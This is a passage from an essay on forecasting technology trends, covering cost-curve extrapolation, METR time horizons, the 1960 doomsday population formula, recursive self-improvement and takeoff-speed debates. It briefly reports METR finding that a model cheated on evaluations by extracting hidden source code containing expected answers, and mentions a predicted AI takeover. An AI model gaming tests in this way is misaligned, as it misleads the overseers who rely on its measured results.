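> σ² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first part, *h*, comes from the future shocks. There are *h* of them, each adds σ² to the squared error, and nothing pulls the price back to the old line. The second part comes from our estimate of the average step, which has a squared error of σ²/*m*. We repeat that mistake every year, so after *h* years it is *h* times as large and its square is *h*² times as large. The two parts are equal when we forecast as far ahead as our data go back. (If *m* is small, Farmer and Lafond also multiply the result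 by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because σ is an estimate too.)

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, polyester and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Their results therefore apply to technologies that we already know are improving. When nuclear power was new, forecasters didn't know whether its cost would fall, and for several decades experts' forecasts for the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

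For the remaining 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in each past year, looked only at the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks that persist, so that a good year tends to be followed by another. When they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. However, they chose 63% to get the best match, and estimates from the technologies' own histories were lower, at about 25%.

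The carry-over makes a large difference to a long forecast. These are the solar prices their method gives, with ranges that should contain the true price about 95% of the time:

| Year | Central forecast | Range if shocks are independent | Range if 63% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 | $0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.24–1.02 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.10–0.89 | $0.07–1.29 |
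| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.69 | $0.02–1.18 |

The chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5% with the carry-over and about 1% without it. So even one of the steadiest trends in technology, measured for 33 years, gives a range whose highest price is about sixty times its lowest.

### Does time cause progress?

Extending a price trend over time applies a general form of Moore's law. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It holds that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This relationship is called an *experience curve*.

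In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws and several others on data very similar to Farmer and Lafond's. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". Farmer and Lafond call the result roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

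The two laws are hard to separate because production often grows at a steady rate. Suppose that cost falls by 20% per doubling of production and production doubles every two years. Both laws then predict a 20% fall every two years. But if production slows and doubles only every four years, Moore's law still predicts that cost will be at 33% of today's level after ten years, while Wright's law predicts 57%. Someone who extends an AI trend by the calendar likewise assumes that whatever else has been growing steadily will keep growing at the same rate.

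### METR's time horizon

Forecasts about AI often use a series of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% *time horizon*. A model's horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model may finish much sooner than the human, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for five hours.

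Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates the time horizon. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%, which is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve held for even shorter tasks, the model would reach 95% at about two minutes.

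In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, now had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR also calculated how quickly the longest horizon had been doubling, and the answer depended on which years it included. This is what each doubling time implies if we start from 320 minutes:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours) |
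|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of window changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Combining the lowest start with the slowest trend, and the highest start with the fastest, gives a forecast of 10 to 211 hours for November 2026.

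Farmer and Lafond's formula doesn't remove this problem. For the trend since 2019, with six yearly steps, a typical error after one year gives a range of 15 to 25 hours if METR's series is as regular as transistor prices were, or 8 to 47 hours if it is as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing. Neither range includes 93 hours, because the formula assumes that the average step never changes, and the dispute is about whether it changed in 2024.

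Their tests give some reason to prefer the long window, since forecasts improved with more past data. But the long window is better only if the underlying rate is constant. The short window would be the better guide if AI developers had found a faster method that they can keep using.

### What METR could measure afterwards

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a careful forecast from early 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

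The measurement was too imprecise to confirm the fast trend, though the result appears to favor it. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the fast trend predicted about 9 hours and the slow one about 7. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range includes both predictions and is also consistent with no progress at all.

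The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. With few longer tasks, luck matters a lot. If a model has an even chance on each of five very long tasks, it will complete at least four of them 19% of the time and look much more capable than it is.

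Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came next, with a horizon of about 16 hours. The fast trend implied about 15 hours by then and the slow one about 9. But in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, reports that one forecaster worried the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all the tasks. Marcus answers that this is true only at 50% success, and that the same tasks can still be used to measure whether a model succeeds 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that a stricter standard would keep the test useful for longer, but it would also make the result more sensitive to faulty tasks. A few impossible tasks would matter little at 50% but a great deal at 95%.

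In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate difficult tasks, one of them a contest to train a small language model quickly.

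On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This counts against the view that progress had stopped at the upper limit of the old test. We can't use it to determine which of the three doubling times was right, because METR changed the test during the year the forecasts covered.

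### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a steadier series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines a model's results on many tests into one score, so an error in any one test matters less. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

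The index can show that one model generally scores better than another, or that the best scores are rising as fast as they did last year, but a score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular job a model can do. METR's horizon is measured in hours, which are easier to picture, but those hours describe the length of METR's own tasks.

Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost the same as METR's trend since 2023. OpenAI's 16.4 points would be one doubling every 111 days. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

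Forecasters have begun to use the index in place of METR's measurements. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it is close to the 37 hours in the middle row of the table. But he inferred it from Anthropic's version of the index, using a relation that held for weaker models, so it is also an extrapolation.

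The estimated trend depends on which models are included, as well as on the choice of index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which can happen without the best model in the world improving any faster. How much of the rest comes from AI speeding up AI research is a separate question.

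### Four conditions for extending a trend

A forecaster has good reason to extend a trend if:

1. the measure stays the same;
2. progress comes from many independent contributions;
3. the inputs keep growing;
4. something justifies the step from the indicator to the outcome.

The forecast depends heavily on the tasks used to measure the trend. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. With the old tasks, the same one-year forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 49 hours instead of 93. METR thinks the new set is better, but says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long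 the others would take. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with televisions, which improved so much over the years that early and late prices aren't for the same product.

Independent contributions make a trend smoother because unexpected gains and shortfalls partly cancel out. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of equal, independent improvements, and the typical error in predicting each one is as large as the improvement. The typical error for the year is then 10% with 100 improvements and 50% with four. The price of solar panels reflects small changes by many manufacturers, while METR's trend follows record-setting models from a few companies that use similar methods. METR used six data points when it first suggested that the rate had been faster since 2024.

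*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster rate comes mainly from the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and gets a reward for those that work. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. If the share started at 1% and grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100% in two years, and the training could then grow only as fast as total computing power. The post therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. The evidence from METR's November update and from Anthropic doesn't show a slowdown yet, but a limit like this is one reason a recent, steep trend can be a worse guide than a longer one.

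The same limit applies to money and electricity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to about $675,000 a day. If a one-gigawatt data center were replaced each year by one that used three times as much power, the fourth replacement would need 81 gigawatts, about a sixth of all the electricity the United States uses. Neither calculation shows that progress is about to stop, since developers may find ways to get more from each dollar and each watt. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has no confidence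 in that conclusion.

### From test scores to work

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people rarely care about the indicator itself. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly by type of task. Even within software, the tasks are easier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself described: a computer can score every task, the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and mistakes seldom do much harm. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Lee adds that at work it is often unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

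These differences matter less to a forecast if they stay the same size. Naam compares the test-based estimates with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and 9 minutes at Google. The test-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would trail the tests by 1.2 years at the fastest of METR's three doubling times and by 2.7 years at the slowest.

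But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the trend in the tests implied. OpenAI's figures for harder tasks don't show this slower growth. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their success rate on the longer tasks in October was therefore higher than their rate in March on tasks half as long. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon went through 1.5 to 2.8 doublings in those seven months, which is about as fast as in METR's tests.

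Both readings could be correct, since AI can improve quickly at tasks it usually fails while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. Both are also less reliable because, as OpenAI points out, staff may give models different tasks as the models improve. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder work, and overstates it if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could easily move the average.

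For work that depends on judgment, there may be no trend to extend yet. As part of its November update, METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The method in this section begins by taking logarithms, so it can't use a count of zero. Predicting when AI will be good at such work requires either a measure that picks up partial success or a reason to think that progress in coding will carry over.

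## Check whether the trend will change its own causes

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for the number of people on Earth in the year *t*:

> *N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

As *t* approaches 2026.87, the divisor shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite. The date was Friday, 13 November 2026.

They had fitted the formula to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and its typical error was only about 7%. They also worked out how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

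The formula comes from an assumption about what makes a population grow. Animals that can't communicate compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. The three researchers argued that people can cooperate, so a larger population may keep its members alive better and grow faster. In the fitted formula, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. With 80 years to go, the next doublings take 40, 20, 10 and 5 years, and so on, so their total never exceeds 80 years.

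This is how the formula compares with the actual population, in billions:

| Date | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For decades the forecast seemed to hold. Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break from the forecast at around 2000.

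But the cause had stopped operating long before that. The population's growth rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen to about 0.8%. From the mid-1970s, the population grew more slowly than the formula required, and it stayed above the formula's projection for another two decades only because it had built up a lead. Anyone who compared the totals in 1994 would have missed a change that had been visible in the growth rate for 25 years.

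Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, while food per person increased. *End of the world in 2026?* criticizes the formula for leaving out finite resources, which is a fair criticism of any formula that reaches infinity but doesn't explain this slowdown. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a loop in which more people produced better technology, which let the population grow faster. Better technology stopped speeding up population growth once richer families chose to have fewer children.

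Even if families had stayed large, the formula would have failed by May 2025. With 18 months left, it required the population to double in about nine months, so every woman and girl on Earth would have had to give birth to twins.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The population formula is one case of a more general equation:

> d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+ε)

*A* is the quantity that grows, *c* sets its initial growth rate, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the growth rate depends on *A*. If ε is zero, *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If ε is positive, the percentage rises as *A* grows, and if ε is negative, it falls. In the population formula, ε is about 1.

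If *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = (1 − ε*ct*)^(−1/ε), which becomes infinite after 1/(ε*c*) years. With initial growth of 50% a year, that takes 10 years if ε = 0.2 and 40 years if ε = 0.05. It never happens if ε = 0. (The growth compounds continuously, so *A* rises by 65% in the first year even then.)

| Year | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 3.05 |
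| 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 32 |
| 9 | 90 | 164 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 148 | 315 | infinite |

After two years, the fastest curve is only 12% above the slowest. A forecaster doesn't know the initial growth rate either, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential curve that grows 56% a year stays within about 3% of the ε = 0.2 curve for the first two years. Measurements of AI are much less precise than that, since METR's range for a single model can span a factor of four or more. We therefore can't tell from the early data whether the growth rate will stay constant or keep rising, so we need evidence about what causes the growth.

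No real quantity becomes infinite, because growth needs materials, energy and time. We can include a limit *M* by multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − *A*/*M*), so that growth slows as *A* approaches *M*. But while *A* is below 1% of *M*, the limit slows growth by less than 1%, so we can't see the limit in the early data either.

Growth can be faster than exponential for a time without becoming infinite. The human population grew this way for many centuries before it slowed down. If growth on the ε = 0.2 curve stopped after nine years, *A* would already have grown 100,000-fold. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) therefore moves too quickly when it argues that AI's growth rate can't literally become infinite and concludes that the obvious alternative is exponential growth. The post adds that exponential growth needn't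 be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially.

### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the return on reinvestment, or how much more intelligence an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. People often call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about how strong the feedback must be for the term to apply.

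Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In the equation above, it means that ε is positive. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve when research effort increases. They estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.
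2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. They have almost no direct evidence about this.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They estimate a value of 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the two quantities is greater than 1, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

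The estimate of the productivity gain per point so far comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 60% of the gain required for the loop to sustain itself.

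A loop at 60% still speeds up progress. If a first improvement makes algorithms 1% better, the better AI eventually adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. At 90%, the total would be 10%. At 100%, each addition would be another 1%, so the total would have no limit.

The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. But if the return has risen recently, an average over 16 points would understate its current level. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the return over those eight would be about twice as high, which is above the threshold.

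The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort grew as they assumed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But they also report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than they assumed, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold rises. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

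### Bottlenecks

The feedback may also weaken as AI improves. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the computing power needed for training falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, training still needs slightly more than 50 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

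Researchers could similarly run short of good training data or computing power for experiments. Or AI could become very good at work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at other jobs. A forecast that AI will soon accelerate its own research might then be correct, even if a forecast about all human work based on it was wrong.

Money can strengthen the loop because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to be slower and leave it out of their calibration.

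Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will grow with the number of AI agents, because more of their work will be wasted or repeated, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This would make ε negative. The post gives good reasons to expect losses, but the outcome depends on their size, and a loop can lose a lot at each step and still sustain itself.

### What Anthropic's figures show

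*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research AI does. The index rates tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude didn't reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

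The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other 74%.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that Anthropic has largely achieved recursive self-improvement by its own definition. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its successor fully autonomously,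 which Claude isn't doing.

The two statements about pace are compatible, because progress can double for reasons other than AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It guessed that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without that contribution would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

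METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that the loop is having an effect, but nobody else can check it. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A faster pace also doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. A feedback loop with 60% of the strength needed for that would raise the pace, which would then level off. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the growth rate keeps rising while the number of people and chips stays the same, but both have changed at Anthropic.

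Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop has only 10–20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, compared with 60% in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that discoveries become harder to find, and that further progress will require much more money and computing power. In September, he also saw no acceleration. At least for Anthropic, METR's November assessment weakens this last point but not the others. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

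The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with him. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years, and that persistence will bring results in both. The comparison's weak point is that answers can be harder to check in AI research. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model may take weeks and thousands of chips.

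### Smooth trends or a sudden break

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether AI progress will stay on a smooth curve. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Yudkowsky expects that AI could go from a modest effect on the economy to overpowering humanity without a four-year doubling in between.

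The underlying disagreement is about what keeps a trend steady. Christiano thinks competition does. If a simple change could make AI vastly more useful, many well-funded developers would be looking for it, and somebody would probably have found a weaker version already. On this view, progress consists of many modest steps, and the curve stays smooth even though nobody can predict each one.

Yudkowsky sees a trend as a side effect of its causes. Human researchers have produced all the past data, and their brains don't get faster when computers do. In 1996 he asked what would happen if computer speeds doubled every two years and AIs running on those computers then took over the research. The next doubling would take two years, and each one after that would take half as long as the one before, so speeds would become infinite after four years. Nothing in the earlier data would have shown this.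 His example leaves out the time it takes to build a chip factory, which doesn't halve when the designers think twice as fast.

He also points out that human brains are similar in structure to chimpanzee brains and only about three times as large, yet can do far more. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology, so a large gain could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies are looking for such gains. This reply is good only where an early, partial version of a method is already useful.

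A steady change in a cause can also produce a sudden change in its effect. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each neutron that split an atom released more neutrons, and each layer raised the average number that went on to split another atom. The reaction died out while that average was below one, but doubled every two minutes once it reached 1.0006. Fermi knew in advance which layer would raise the average past one, because he had measured how the neutrons multiplied as the reactor grew. If researchers could measure the AI feedback loop that well, they could predict even a sudden break in the trend.

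Smooth growth can also be fast. If the economy grew along the same kind of curve as the 1960 population formula, it would finish a four-year doubling four years before the curve reached infinity and start a one-year doubling two years later. Christiano's prediction would come true, but the end of the four-year doubling would give people two years' warning before the one-year doubling began.

Christiano's own expectations are now much closer to this than to slow change. After METR's assessment, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi agrees with the direction of such updates but worries that some people are going too far. He thinks the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%.

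So far, the evidence from 2026 fits Christiano's picture of gradual change. The share of research that Claude leads rose over several months, and the pace roughly doubled rather than jumping a hundredfold. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because a feedback loop still below the threshold would look much the same on either view.

### When people react to the forecast

People can also change a trend because they have heard where it leads. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship in past data may disappear when a government starts to rely on it, an argument known as the *Lucas critique*. For example, countries had tended to have low unemployment when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they raised wages to match, and in the 1970s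 many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

The measured trends in AI come mostly from years in which governments left developers alone, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if governments intervened or more companies paused training. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic notes that its measurements would probably change if companies coordinated to slow down.

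It might seem that a forecaster can never be right about people who respond to forecasts. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this isn't so. Suppose that an AI disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that people take more precautions the higher the published risk *p* is, so that:

> true risk = 0.5 − 0.4*p*

If the forecaster publishes 50%, the true risk falls to 30%, and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 30%, people relax and the true risk is 38%. But a forecast of about 36% produces a true risk of about 36%. We find this forecast by solving *p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5 ÷ 1.4.

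Grunberg and Modigliani's result holds whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast causes only a tiny change in the outcome. If we plot the true risk against the published one, both from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The forecaster still has to know the curve to find that point, which is hard for a new technology.

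If the reaction isn't continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that a government does nothing until the published risk reaches 40%, then acts and cuts the risk from 50% to 20%. Any forecast below 40% leaves the true risk at 50%, and any forecast of 40% or more makes it 20%. The forecaster can still correctly publish that the risk is 50% if the government doesn't act and 20% if it does. A single forecast can also be correct if the government's response is uncertain. If the government had a one in three chance of acting on a forecast of 40%, the true risk would be 0.5 − 0.3 ÷ 3, which is 40%.

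A forecaster may also want to be wrong. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe the human population would become infinite, and was using his equation to get people's attention. He and his colleagues wanted governments to cut the birth rate by about half. If the forecast had persuaded governments to do so, it would have served its purpose even though it turned out wrong. But birth rates also fell in countries such as Brazil, where the government had no policy of limiting births, so the forecast probably deserves little of the credit. Anyone who excuses a failed warning by saying that people heeded it should be able to show who acted on it and what they did.

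Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. By the 1990s, the industry was publishing roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Companies that made chip-factory equipment knew that they would lose orders if their machines were late, and that nobody could use the machines if they were much too early. Chipmakers expected to lose customers to competitors if they fell behind the schedule. Moore came to call his prediction more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

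A shared target can help people coordinate, but it can't remove physical limits. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but the chips got too hot, and Intel stopped below 4.

A trend in AI can become a target in the same way. Suppose investors will pay for enough data centers to give a certain AI system a 70% chance of existing by 2030, but only if forecasters put its chance at 50% or more. Without that investment, its chance is 20%. A published forecast of either 70% or 20% would then be correct. If a forecaster published 70% and turned out to be well calibrated, that would not show the outcome was settled beforehand, because publishing 20% would have been just as accurate and would have made the system much less likely.

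## Compare the methods with past forecasts

A forecast about a technology can cover whether people will build it, when, and what it will change. Forecasters often get one of these right and the others wrong, so each needs its own score.

Leonardo da Vinci was right to conclude from birds that people would fly one day, but the date was much harder to predict. In 1901, after a disappointing season with their gliders, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. They made their first powered flight in 1903. Orville later recalled that they had also expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible.

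### Arguments from physical possibility

In 1945 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued from physics that satellites could carry communications around the world. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth is proportional to its distance from the Earth's center raised to the power 3/2. The Moon is about 384,000 km away and takes 27.3 days. For an orbit of one day, the distance must be smaller by a factor of 27.3^(2/3), or about 9, which gives roughly 42,000 km. A satellite at that distance above the equator turns with the Earth, so it stays at a fixed point in the sky. Three such satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere.

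Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) credits Clarke with being about 19 years ahead of his time on communications satellites. But Clarke guessed that they were perhaps half a century away, so his date was about thirty years too late. He also expected them to be space stations with people on board.

Epoch AI cites Clarke, along with Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, to argue that more people should work out how hard particular future technologies would be to build. They would choose a technology, state their assumptions about the AI workers, and estimate how long those workers would need. They wouldn't have to guess what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. But if the expert-level AIs couldn't, we still wouldn't know whether smarter ones could.

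Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples, and that the picture might look "far less rosy" if we could see every failed attempt. Some of the failures are well known. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. The Sun had already shown that fusion was possible, as birds had for flight, but no fusion power station supplies electricity yet. In 1974 another physicist, Gerard O'Neill, calculated that people could build rotating space colonies from materials mined on the Moon. He thought the first, with 10,000 inhabitants, could be ready as early as 1988, but nobody has built one.

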